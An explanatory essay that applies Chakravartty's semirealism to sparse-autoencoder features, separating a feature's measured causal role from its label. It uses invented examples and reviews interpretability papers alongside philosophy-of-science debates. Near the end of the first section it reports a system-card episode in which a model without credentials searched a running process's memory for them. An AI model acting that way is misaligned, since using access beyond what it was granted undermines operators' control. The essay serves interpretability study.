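# Believing in what a neural network feature does and believing in what it is called

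## What are a feature, its causal role and its label?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by identifying parts inside the network and working out what each one does. Much of the work on language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, concerns parts called features. Researchers usually have measurements of what makes a feature active and of what changes when they turn it up or down. They usually also have a label, a short phrase such as "references to coffee" that is meant to convey what the feature is about. One can trust the measurements and doubt the label, and the measurements are sometimes much better supported. Philosophers of science have discussed a similar split in scientific theories. According to one position, semirealism, we should believe in the properties that investigators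 have detected but need not believe in the other properties that a theory attributes to its objects.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. The list for one token at one layer is a vector, written h below. In a real model h has thousands of entries. If it had two, it would be a point on graph paper, and a direction would be an arrow on the same paper. To find how far h extends along an arrow w, multiply their matching entries and add the products, which gives the single number w·h.

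Studying single neurons, each of which supplies one entry of the list, works badly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network has more features than neurons and fits them in by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, causing some interference between features.

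Definitions of "feature" vary. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, define features as the basic units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and warn that these units need not match any human concept. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, defines a feature as a number computed inside the network and a concept as a characteristic that an input may or may not have. It counts a feature as interpretable if its values track the presence of a single concept. In this report, a feature is a direction in activation space, treated as one unit that can be more or less active, whether or not it corresponds to a concept.

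### The sparse autoencoder

To find these directions, researchers commonly train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

f = ReLU(w·h + b)

Here w is the feature's encoder direction, b is a constant that normally acts as a threshold, and ReLU is the operation that replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds h by adding up the features' own directions, each multiplied by its activation:

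h = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + error

The d's are the decoder directions, c is a fixed vector, and the error is whatever the sum fails to capture. Training reduces both the size of the error and a penalty on the total amount of feature activation. The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse, meaning that most features are zero on any given token. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, a heavier penalty leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

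In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term, outside any feature.

The autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations it receives, and its training uses no information about what a feature does. Bricken and colleagues point out that the resulting features could therefore reflect patterns in the text alone and be irrelevant to how the network works. Because of this, a feature's effects are also a fair test of it. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

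### A feature worked through with numbers

In an invented example, a network's activations have only two entries. One feature has the same encoder and decoder direction, w = d = (0.6, 0.8), and its threshold constant is b = −1. When the model is partway through a prescription, its activations are h = (2, 1). Then w·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the feature's value is f = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1.

Ablation means removing the feature's contribution and observing what changes. The contribution is f × d = (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting it from h leaves (1.4, 0.2). Liu and Deng (2026) use ablation for the causal tests in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They hold the other components fixed, so they can attribute any later change to the feature.

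The effect of ablation can be seen in the model's output. A language model's final step turns activations into a score for each possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability. Suppose the score for "mg" is simply u·h, with u = (1, 0.5), although in a real network further layers usually come between h and the score. Before ablation the score is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and afterwards it is 1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. This one-point drop cuts the odds of "mg" relative to any token whose score has not changed by a factor of about 2.7.

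Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction during a run to change the output. Raising the invented feature's activation from 1 to 3 adds 2 × d to h, which changes h to (3.2, 2.6) and raises the score for "mg" to 4.5. Templeton and colleagues steer in much the same way. They split the activations into reconstruction and error, fix one feature at a chosen value within the reconstruction, leave the error unchanged and let the rest of the network run. When they set a feature that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Interesting results typically required values outside the range the feature reaches on ordinary text, so steering often shows what a direction can do under conditions that don't otherwise occur in the network.

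One prescription tells us little about the invented feature. The table adds two more texts.

| Text | h | f | Score for "mg" | Score after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prescription with a dose | (2, 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| A recipe with weighed ingredients | (1, 1.75) | 1 | 1.875 | 0.875 |
| Advice to see a doctor, with no quantities | (1.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The column for f is the start of the feature's response profile, the record of which inputs activate the feature and how strongly. The last two columns are part of its effect profile, which describes how the network's later computation and output change when somebody raises, lowers or removes the feature. Together the two profiles make up the feature's causal role.

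Neither profile determines the other, because the response depends on w and b, while the effect depends on d and everything downstream of it. If we change the decoder direction to (0.5, −1) and keep the encoder the same, the feature is active on exactly the same texts as before. But ablating it on the prescription now gives (1.5, 2), so the score for "mg" is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, the same as without ablation. Training limits how far the two directions can differ, since a feature has to help rebuild the activations that switched it on, and Liu and Deng report that encoder and decoder directions line up closely in the autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Even so, activation can be a poor guide to effect. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active each feature was and how much ablating it changed the output. Two prompts are a small sample,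 but the correlation is low enough to support the rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) that a causal claim about a feature needs an intervention and a measurement of what follows.

### The role claim and the label claim

Another language model usually writes a feature's label. It receives the texts on which the feature is most active and writes a phrase to fit them. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) observe in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that a label made this way is based only on activations and is initially independent of the feature's influence on the output.

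Suppose the texts at the top of the invented feature's list are all prescriptions, and the feature is labelled "medical advice". The role claim is that the feature has a stated, measured causal role: it is active on quantities with units, in both prescriptions and recipes, and removing it lowers the score for "mg" by one point for each unit of activation. The label claim is that the feature responds to, brings about or represents medical advice. The table supports the role claim and counts against the label claim, because the feature is active on a recipe and inactive on advice to see a doctor.

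For the word "represents" in that definition, Ronge and colleagues use a two-part test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active on instances of the concept and if manipulating the part changes the concept's role in what the model predicts. By this standard, a label has to fit both profiles. People who use the word more loosely accept a label once it fits the response profile. The choice of standard matters, as one of the four possible combinations of true and false shows.

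Claims about what a feature does and what it is called can both be true. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that they describe as responding to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. In the passages they examined, ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The feature misses the common prefix "al-", where a different feature is active, but "Arabic script" is still a fair name for what the feature responds to and promotes. They chose the example because it is easy to check. A computer can tell whether a character is Arabic, but nobody has a comparable test for medical advice.

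A claim about a feature's causal role can be true even when its label is false. The invented feature is one example. One real example is a feature labeled "references to coffee" that Ronge and colleagues found active on the word "coffin".

A claim about a feature's role can be false even when its label is correct. Imagine a feature that is active on all medical advice and on nothing else, with the decoder direction (0.5, −1) from above. A researcher sees this pattern and reports that the feature makes the model produce doses. Ablating the feature doesn't change the score for "mg", so the reported role is wrong, but "medical advice" still correctly describes what the feature responds to. Templeton and colleagues note a similar possibility, that a feature could respond consistently to one thing and have no function at all. Under Freiesleben's test, however, the label would also fail if manipulating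 the feature made no difference to medical advice anywhere in the output, so this combination depends on the looser standard.

The claim about what a feature does and the label can both be false. Suppose a researcher looks at five texts, all of them prescriptions written as numbered lists. The researcher reports that the feature is active on prescriptions and makes drug names more likely, and labels it "medical advice". In a larger sample, the feature is active on numbered lists of every kind, and ablating it affects only the prediction of the next number in the list.

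The two claims also need different evidence. Ablating the invented feature on a thousand prescriptions would firmly establish that it raises the score for "mg" there, but it wouldn't help us decide between the labels "medical advice" and "quantities with units", because we would expect the same drop in the score under either label. The recipe and the doctor's advice do decide between them, because on those texts we would expect different results under each label. A role claim can therefore have excellent support even when the feature's label has hardly been tested.

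### Why the difference matters

People read labels because there are too many underlying texts to read. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, and the company's researchers use features to look for signs that a model is distressed or aware that it is being evaluated. An intervention, however, acts on the feature's direction, so the label's wording doesn't affect the result. If an engineer subtracted the invented feature to stop a model from giving medical advice, the model would still produce the sentence about seeing a doctor and would get worse at recipes.

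Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) picked out features by the contexts in which they are active, and concluded that there is no inherent reason why those contexts should correspond to a feature's effect on the output.

The problem has since appeared in a safety assessment, the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one episode, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched for them in the memory of a running process. The investigators amplified a feature that they describe as representing "unsafe and risky code". Strong amplification suppressed the search, although one would expect the opposite from the label. Often this was because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. Steering in the opposite direction also suppressed the search, but in those runs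 the model worked on the task by ordinary means and never took up the idea of searching memory.

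## Which parts of a theory does semirealism say to believe?

Semirealism is the position that we have reason to believe in the detected properties described by a successful scientific theory, and should withhold belief about the rest. The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty introduced it in *Semirealism* (1998) and developed it in *A Metaphysics for Scientific Realism* (2007), mainly in the chapter *Selective scepticism*. He meant it to answer an argument from the history of science.

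### The record of abandoned theories

Scientific realists hold that our best theories are approximately true, including their descriptions of things nobody can see, such as electrons. They usually argue that these theories let people predict and manipulate nature so well that it would be a miracle if the descriptions were badly wrong. Antirealists accept the predictions but decline to believe the descriptions of what can't be observed.

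One of the main arguments against realism is the pessimistic induction from the history of science. Ancient astronomers placed the heavenly bodies on crystalline spheres. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston, and many scientists around 1800 took heat to be a fluid called caloric. Able people believed these theories, and later scientists rejected them. By induction, today's theories will probably be rejected too, so we shouldn't believe them. Larry Laudan published a much-discussed version of the argument in 1981.

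Some realists dispute the list of failures, arguing that many of the rejected theories shouldn't count because they came from immature sciences or made no new predictions. Chakravartty doesn't try to settle the dispute, because that would take exhaustive historical research, and assumes that serious discontinuity is common. He is willing to grant that past theories were false and that present ones probably are too. But a false theory can have true parts, and a realist who can identify the parts likely to be true can still defend belief in them.

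Kyle Stanford made the challenge harder in a 2006 book by arguing that scientists regularly fail to think of rival theories that fit the available evidence just as well, and that later scientists adopt some of those rivals. We are probably in the same situation now. Chakravartty grants this too in *What you don't know can't hurt you* (2007), and gives the same reply, that parts of a theory can be right even if there is a better theory nobody has yet thought of. Stanford had two worries about such replies, and semirealism has to answer both. The realist might have to give up so much that little worth defending is left, and might be able to identify the trustworthy parts only afterwards, by looking at which parts later theories kept.

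### What entity realism and structural realism contribute

Entity realists believe in the things that scientists can causally interact with, but stay sceptical about the theories that describe them. Ian Hacking pointed out that physicists use electrons as tools for studying other subatomic processes, and argued that people who use a thing in this way can't doubt that it exists. Nancy Cartwright argued that accepting a causal explanation means accepting that the cause is real. If we accept that a laser knocked an electron out of an atom, we have to accept that the laser light is real.

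Chakravartty agrees with entity realists that causal contact is the best reason for believing in something unobservable, but he thinks they are mistaken about what that contact supports. To know that electrons exist, we have to know something about how they affect our instruments, and they affect instruments through their properties. So we can't believe in electrons without believing in at least some of the properties that theories attribute to them.

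Entity realism also oversimplifies history. J. J. Thomson, Robert Millikan and Ernest Rutherford all investigated what we now call the electron, but they had very different ideas of what it was, so it is a little misleading to say that they believed in the same thing. As Chakravartty observes, they did all believe in negative charge, and experiments on charged things supported that belief throughout.

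Structural realists believe in the relations that a theory's equations describe. John Worrall revived the position in 1989, following Henri Poincaré, with an example from the theory of light. In the early nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel wrote equations for how much light a surface reflects. He took light to be a vibration in the aether, a mechanical medium that was supposed to carry it. Physicists later gave up the aether, but Fresnel's equations follow unchanged from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. Other structural realists go further and hold that only relations exist, with no objects underneath them.

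"Structure" is hard to define here. On Bertrand Russell's purely formal definition, two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that, whenever a relation holds between members of one system, a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. It doesn't matter what the relations are. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman objected in 1928 that knowledge of structure in this sense is almost empty. Suppose somebody claims that three hidden things stand in a relation that puts them in order from first to last. We can list any three things in any order and let the relation be "comes earlier in the list", so any three things satisfy the claim and we learn only how many there are.

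Philosophers still argue about how serious this problem is, but a different definition of structure avoids it. In *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism* (2004), Chakravartty defines structures as relations between properties of things themselves, such as mass, charge, volume and temperature, and calls them concrete structures. We know a concrete structure if we know that the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks at a constant temperature, but not if we know only that some quantity rises as another falls.

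The properties in these relations are causal, meaning they dispose the things that have them to behave in certain ways. For example, a body with mass is disposed to accelerate when a force acts on it. So if we know such a relation, we also know something about the nature of the things it relates. Worrall's version of structural realism rules out this kind of knowledge.

Worrall's advice also doesn't say which equations to trust. Fresnel's contemporaries wrote equations for the inner workings of the aether that later theories dropped, and a realist who trusted equations simply because they were equations would have trusted those too. Chakravartty fills this gap with the entity realists' test, asking which relations scientists have made causal contact with.

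### Detection properties and auxiliary properties

This test divides the properties that a theory attributes to its objects into detection properties and auxiliary properties. Chakravartty defines detection properties as "causal properties one has managed to detect", meaning that our instruments respond to them in a regular way. He defines auxiliary properties as "any other putative properties attributed to particulars by theories", where a particular is an individual object, event or process.

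An auxiliary property may be real or a fiction, and the detections made so far don't settle which. The right attitude is therefore to suspend judgement or be sceptical, though new evidence can change that. General relativity implied in 1915 that the Sun bends passing starlight by a certain amount, and astronomers first measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919. Neutrinos and DNA are Chakravartty's own examples of successful searches in *Realism in the Desert and in the Jungle* (2012). Physicists searched for the aether without success and eventually dropped the idea. Auxiliary properties are useful even when they turn out to be fictions, because they give experimenters something to look for.

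Belief should also come in degrees. We can be most confident about properties that people manipulate precisely, less confident about those they have only detected, and least confident about those with which their contact is slight or speculative.

### Fresnel's equations

Fresnel's equations describe a beam of light meeting the boundary between two media, such as air and glass. Some of the light bounces off, and the rest passes through at a new angle. The equations treat the beam as two components, polarized in planes at right angles to each other, which a polarizing filter can separate. For the component polarized in the plane that contains the beams, the reflected light obeys

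R/I = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

For the component polarized at right angles to that plane, it obeys

R′/I′ = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

Here i is the angle between the incoming beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r is the corresponding angle for the beam inside the glass. I² and R² are the intensities of the incoming and reflected light, so (R/I)² is the fraction of the light that the surface reflects. The same is true of I′ and R′. Two more equations describe the light that passes through.

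Suppose light strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees. Inside the glass the beam runs at about 28 degrees, so i − r is about 17 degrees and i + r is about 73 degrees. The tangent equation gives a ratio of about 0.09, so the glass reflects just under 1% of that component. The sine equation gives a ratio of about 0.3, so the glass reflects about 9% of the other. An unpolarized beam contains equal amounts of both, so the glass reflects about 5% of it, which anyone can check with a lamp, a sheet of glass and a light meter.

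To use the equations this way, we have to suppose that light has an intensity and a direction. Fresnel also thought that a wave had to be a disturbance in something, as a water wave is a disturbance in water, so he took R² to be the intensity of a vibration in the aether. We didn't need that assumption to get from 45 degrees to 5%. The calculation and its result stayed the same when experiments failed to find the aether and physicists came to describe light as an oscillation of electromagnetic fields. In Chakravartty's terms, intensity is a detection property, and being the intensity of a vibration in the aether was an auxiliary one.

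Chakravartty also counts the electromagnetic field as auxiliary in the narrow context of these four equations, even though it belongs to a newer theory, because the equations don't require it. Reasons to believe in the field have to come from outside these equations.

### Drawing the line

Chakravartty proposes what he calls a minimal interpretation of the equations that scientists use to describe a process of detection. We take each variable to name a property, and understand that property only as a disposition to stand in the relations that the equations describe. Everything else in the theory is auxiliary. In Newton's second law, F = ma, for example, we keep masses and accelerations but leave out Newton's further belief that accelerations are relative to absolute space.

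The restriction is severe because it often excludes the parts of a theory that explain why its equations hold. Fresnel may have been unable to imagine an intensity of light without an aether, but Chakravartty replies that this would be a fact about Fresnel's psychology. Later physicists kept the intensity and discarded the aether, so the two can be separated.

He also argues that the minimal parts should last, because new theories have to account for the behaviour of the same instruments. Any replacement for the theory of electromagnetism will have to give the right speed for light, and it could hardly do that without something like Maxwell's equations. Fresnel's equations survived exactly, which is unusual. More often, the old equations approximate the new ones or hold only in special cases. Laudan objected that some laws of classical mechanics can't be special cases of relativity, because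 they refer to an aether that relativity leaves out. A semirealist would expect the aether to be dropped, since it was an auxiliary part of the theory.

The procedure is less obviously suited to sciences that use few equations. A biologist may report, without an equation, that an enzyme speeds up the breakdown of a compound. But the evidence for the enzyme comes from tests in which measured quantities depend on one another, and Chakravartty applies the minimal interpretation to those relations.

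The argument from instruments gives us a better reason to expect the equations to survive than to believe in the properties. An antirealist could agree that every future theory must reproduce the 5% figure, but add that this gives us only a lasting pattern in meter readings. Chakravartty acknowledges that antirealists will interpret the equations differently. His argument is meant only for people who already think that science can tell us about unobservable things and want to know how much of a theory to believe.

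### Psillos's objections

Stathis Psillos is also a scientific realist, but he doubts that the distinction between detection and auxiliary properties can identify which parts of a theory to believe. He set out his doubts in *Semirealism or Neo-Aristotelianism?* (2012), and Chakravartty answered them in *Realism in the Desert and in the Jungle*.

One complaint about the distinction between detected and auxiliary properties is that a property can be auxiliary this year and detected next year, so calling it auxiliary tells us only that nobody has detected it yet. Psillos thinks this makes the distinction a practical convenience with no bearing on what we know. Chakravartty replies that whether anybody has detected a property is a fact that should affect our belief in it. The reply succeeds, because a distinction based on evidence should change when the evidence does.

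Detection also comes in degrees. It often works through a long chain of causes and instruments, and Psillos sees no clear point on the chain at which a property stops being detected and becomes auxiliary. Chakravartty doubts that the chain's length matters much, since a long chain can be reliable and a short one dubious. He says our belief should be weak where the evidence for a detection is weak. This is enough to preserve the distinction between detected and auxiliary properties, because a gradual boundary still leaves clear cases on either side. But it leaves open how much evidence is enough, and two semirealists could disagree about whether to believe in the source of the same faint signal.

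Psillos next objects that the split is ad hoc. Perhaps we just call properties "detection properties" if later theories kept them and "auxiliary properties" if later theories dropped them. If so, the claim that detection properties survive is true by definition and is no answer to the pessimistic induction. Chakravartty replies that we can apply his criterion today, by asking which properties scientists have detected, without waiting to see what the next theory retains.

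This works as a defence of the definition. The definition mentions causal contact but not survival, so it allows for a well-detected property that later scientists reject, though a few such cases would count heavily against semirealism. The historical evidence that detected properties survive is less secure, because philosophers chose the Fresnel example knowing how it had turned out. A better test would be to sort the properties in several current theories now and see, decades later, which ones had lasted.

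Gentile and Lucero (2024), in *On the Explanatory Power of Dispositional Realism*, renewed the worry about hindsight. They argued that only a later view can show which auxiliary properties deserved belief, and that a criterion fixed in advance may exclude properties we have good reason to believe in. One of their examples was Jean Perrin's work on atoms, which persuaded many scientists that atoms exist. Chakravartty (2024) replied that Perrin's experiments supported belief in atoms at the time, without the help of a later theory. He is right, and a rule about evidence is not flawed just because it recommends caution before the evidence arrives.

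Gentile and Lucero also called the union of entity realism and structural realism an inconvenient marriage. Chakravartty answered that he had joined only the best insights of the two views, and that these are compatible. We need to know some relations to establish that an entity exists, and many structural realists allow some knowledge of entities.

Psillos has a stronger objection when he asks how we pick out the detection properties. If we can do it without the theory, we don't need to interpret the theory minimally to find them. If we need the theory, we must have interpreted it already, and probably more than minimally. For example, a number on the light meter's display counts as a detection of intensity only if we know something about what light does to the sensor.

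Chakravartty accepts that we usually start by understanding the whole theory, but we can understand a claim without believing it. Once we know what Fresnel meant by a vibration in the aether, we can ask whether the evidence supports it, and we can continue to believe in the intensity while suspending judgement about the rest.

This answer is incomplete, because to accept the meter's reading as a detection we have to believe some theory about the meter, not merely understand it. Chakravartty himself says that we may regard every judgement of successful detection as an inference to the best explanation of what the instruments show. Explanatory reasoning therefore helps us decide what counts as detected, even though it can't by itself justify believing in an auxiliary property. This causes little trouble in the case of light, because we can calibrate a meter against known sources without mentioning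 the aether. In other cases, the beliefs we need in order to recognise a detection may include ones that a minimal interpretation would leave out.

Psillos adds that a minimal reading of Fresnel's equations gives us only a phenomenological law, a regularity in what we observe, and omits the mechanism behind it. Chakravartty replies that the intensity of an electromagnetic disturbance can be a detection property even when we can't sense the disturbance. So semirealists believe in more than appearances. The reply doesn't supply the missing mechanism, but Chakravartty is content to go without it where the evidence is lacking.

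A last objection, from Psillos, is that Chakravartty seems to apply a double standard. He believes in a scientific property only if it has been detected, but he also believes in dispositions and causal necessity, which no instrument detects, because they help to explain the world. Chakravartty replies that metaphysics has to rely on explanation because detection is impossible there in principle, and he admits that people with different explanatory tastes will reach different conclusions. In 2024 he repeated that readers who prefer a thinner account of dispositions can adopt it and still be semirealists. Psillos could therefore be right about the metaphysics without undermining Chakravartty's advice about which scientific properties to believe in.

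### Is it enough that something is there?

A realist could try to avoid all this sorting by believing only that something causes the observations. The causal theory of reference seems to make this possible. It holds that people introduce a word such as "electron" for whatever is causing certain observations, and that the word keeps referring to that thing however much their descriptions of it change. Thomson and a present-day physicist would then be talking about the same particle, and the history of changing theories would seem a much weaker objection to realism.

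Chakravartty calls this strategy "a poison chalice for realism", because the belief it protects is almost trivially true. Nearly every observation has some cause. If "electron" meant only "whatever makes this tube glow", electrons would exist as soon as the tube glowed, whatever the cause turned out to be. We couldn't be wrong that they exist, but we would know almost nothing about them. An experiment could, however, refute the claim that the cause carries negative charge, because that claim implies that a positively charged plate will attract the beam.

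Chakravartty still thinks that reference needs a causal element, since scientists keep improving their descriptions of things they have already named. But he requires fairly specific, well-detected dispositions, not just a vague causal role, to carry over from the old theory to the new one. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested that Mendel's "gene" referred to what we now describe as configurations of DNA and their products, because these play the causal role that Mendel gave to genes. Chakravartty finds this too permissive as a general strategy for realists.

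Chakravartty's test case is oxygen. Joseph Priestley believed that burning things give off phlogiston, and he called air that contained none "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier explained burning by the absorption of oxygen. Oxygen was responsible for what Priestley saw, so a bare causal theory of reference implies that he was talking about oxygen. Chakravartty disagrees because oxygen has a fixed chemical composition, whereas many different mixtures of gases could lack phlogiston, and those mixtures would behave in very different ways. The two theories attribute such different properties that he doesn't think a realist should treat "dephlogisticated air" and "oxygen" as names for the same thing.

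Michel Ghins takes the opposite view in *Semirealism, Concrete Structures and Theory Change* (2012). Priestley and Lavoisier both produced a gas in the laboratory and could identify it by perception before they attributed any theoretical properties to it. They were describing the same gas, although what Priestley said about it was false and what Lavoisier said was true. Ghins treats electrons and genes similarly. We can't perceive electrons, but we can identify them as whatever causes certain luminous effects under precise laboratory conditions, so theories about them can change and still be about the same things. He thinks Chakravartty has to deny this because Chakravartty identifies objects with sets of properties, so that a new set of properties means a new object.

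Chakravartty replies that only detection properties matter for reference, so a theory can lose many auxiliary properties and still be about the same thing. This answers the general charge but makes the oxygen example awkward for him. Nobody ever detected phlogiston, so being free of it looks like an auxiliary property, and so does the variable composition that follows from that definition of the gas. The properties Priestley did detect, such as making a candle burn vigorously, are properties of oxygen. By Chakravartty's own rule, then, there is a good case that Priestley was referring to oxygen. In his reply to Ghins, he keeps his view of the example but calls it a judgement call. Realists have to demand enough continuity that reference isn't trivial, but not so much that hardly any scientific term keeps its reference when theories change.

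Ghins doesn't think that sameness of reference is enough for realism either. He argues that we should believe what physicists tell us about electrons because independent methods of measuring their charge, mass and spin agree. He and Chakravartty are close on that question, but they disagree about what makes these beliefs be about the same thing. Ghins traces this back to perception, while Chakravartty thinks it depends on the detected properties themselves.

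## How does the distinction between detected and auxiliary properties apply to a feature?

Nobody appears to have applied semirealism to neural network features in print, though several works connect features with the wider debate about scientific realism. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe mechanistic interpretability as a type of scientific realism that aims to find the one true algorithm behind a network's behaviour, citing Chakravartty among others. But a semirealist doesn't have to believe in one true algorithm, only in the parts of an explanation that somebody has detected. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts the miracle argument for realism to explanations of networks, but grants that there may be no test for whether a feature is real.

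*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) sorts five machine learning papers by the kind of structuralism each implies. It places three under structural idealism, the view that people impose structures on experience for their own purposes, and none under structural realism. It lists Chakravartty's 2007 book as a reference but doesn't use the distinction between detection and auxiliary properties. The result is also weak evidence about features, because one person did all the sorting and the five papers date from 2020 or earlier, before sparse autoencoders became a common tool for studying language models.

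Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence for sparse autoencoder features, comes closest to the idea itself. It argues that a label such as "deception" implies realism, the belief that the model has a concept of deception, when the evidence supports only operationalism, here the claim that the direction is active on texts people call deceptive. A semirealist takes a position between the two, believing that the direction has a real disposition, which it would have even if nobody had run the tests, but suspending judgement about whether the model has the concept.

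The definitions used below are therefore Chakravartty's and the measurements come from interpretability research, but the match between them is a reconstruction.

### Matching the parts

To apply the distinction, we need an object, a description that attributes properties to it, and some causal contact with it. The object is a direction in the activation space of a particular network. The description, which a researcher might find in a catalogue of features, lists the texts on which the feature is active, the outputs it promotes and its label. Researchers make causal contact with the direction by running texts through the network and measuring how active the feature is, and by ablating or steering the feature and observing the output.

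A feature's measured responses and effects correspond to detection properties, since they are the causal properties that researchers have detected. Chakravartty holds that a causal property consists entirely in the dispositions it gives to whatever has it. Applied to a feature, this means believing that its direction is disposed to be active on certain texts and to change the output in certain ways. This belief goes beyond the experimental results, because a disposition also covers texts that nobody has tried. But we can believe in some of a feature's dispositions without knowing all of them. Chakravartty points out that we can recognise a mass by its effect on a balance without knowing the many other relations it can enter into.

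According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), researchers usually check a feature's label by steering that feature alone at one typical strength. Results from steering it at other strengths or in combination with other features can change the label. A semirealist would count the effect observed in the original test as detected and leave open what happens under the other conditions.

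For a feature, the counterpart of auxiliary properties is whatever the label attributes to it beyond its recorded responses. The label "the letters c-o-f-f" adds almost nothing to a good record of responses, while "deception" adds a lot because it suggests that the feature would be active on lies and inactive on jokes and fiction. A single label can therefore cover both detected and auxiliary properties.

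### The "medical advice" feature under a minimal interpretation

Suppose a catalogue describes the invented "medical advice" feature like this:

*The feature represents medical advice. It is active when the network recognises that a text gives medical advice, and it makes the network recommend a dose.*

A minimal interpretation starts from the equations. With h₁ and h₂ as the two entries of h, the feature's value is

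f = ReLU(0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ − 1)

Ablation subtracts f × (0.6, 0.8) from h. Because the score for "mg" is h₁ + 0.5h₂, the score falls by f × (0.6 + 0.4), which is just f. We take f to name a property, and understand that property only through its relations to texts and scores. The description becomes:

*The direction is active at a strength of 1 on a prescription and on a recipe, and inactive on advice to see a doctor. Removing its contribution lowers the score for "mg" by one point for each unit of activation.*

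| Claim | What to do with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the prescription and the recipe, inactive on the doctor's advice | Keep | Researchers read these values directly |
| Ablation lowers the "mg" score by one point per unit | Keep | Researchers intervened and measured the drop |
| Active on quantities with units in general | Keep, with low confidence | Only three texts support it |
| Active on medical advice in general | Reject | The feature is inactive on advice to see a doctor |
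| The network recognises a text as medical advice | Set aside | Nobody has tested for recognition |
| The feature makes the network recommend doses | Set aside | A higher score for "mg" could also come from copying or describing a dose |

When researchers had tried only the prescription, they couldn't tell whether the feature was active on medical advice in general. Being active on medical advice was therefore an auxiliary property, and they could set that claim aside without rejecting it. The other two texts then refuted it. Further texts might confirm "quantities with units", which is also a kind of label. We could avoid general terms by listing the three texts and their values, but we couldn't use the list to predict the feature's value on a fourth.

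The equation for f also differs from Fresnel's equations in that no experiment could refute it, because f is by definition whatever the encoder computes. The claims that could be false are about which texts make f large and what ablating the feature does to the output, so a semirealist needs evidence for those claims.

### Two meanings of "detect"

In semirealism, a feature's detection properties are the properties of the feature that investigators detect. Engineers also say that a feature detects something in the text, such as Arabic script. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* uses "detect" in the engineers' sense when it lists reliably detecting a concept among the criteria for a feature with a single meaning.

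A photographer uses a light meter to detect the intensity of light. A technician who tests the meter detects properties of the meter, such as how its reading drifts in the cold. Researchers who study a feature are like the technician, and they can establish very precisely that a feature is a poor detector. For example, Ronge and colleagues have good evidence that their "references to coffee" feature is active on the word "coffin". That response is a detection property of the feature, even though the feature doesn't reliably detect coffee. Similarly, calling the invented feature a medical advice detector doesn't make "medical advice" one of its detection properties.

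### A role, a unit and a label

A well-supported claim about a direction's causal role doesn't entail that the network itself works with that direction as a unit, or that the direction's label is true. These are three separate claims, though people can easily infer the second from the first and then the third from the second.

The invented network shows why a causal role isn't enough to make a direction a unit that the network uses. No autoencoder picked out the horizontal direction (1, 0), but the activations extend along it by 2 on the prescription, 1 on the recipe and 1.5 on the doctor's advice. Removing that contribution lowers the score for "mg" by 2, 1 and 1.5 points. The horizontal direction therefore has a definite causal role, and so does every other direction on the graph paper. We can't tell from these effects which direction, if any, is a unit of the network's own computation.

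The same problem arises with real autoencoders. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that a sparse autoencoder's features are only one way to divide up a network's activity. Autoencoders trained independently can learn different features, while the subspaces those features occupy stay much the same. A subspace is the set of all points that a group of directions can reach in combination. In the two-entry example, two autoencoders might learn different pairs of arrows, although both pairs can reach every point on the sheet.

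The number of features also depends on experimenters' choices, such as the size of the dictionary. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this is a problem only if we assume that each network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real mechanism. The post *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* raises a related difficulty with defining features as the basic steps of a network's algorithm, because there might be no unique clean algorithm.

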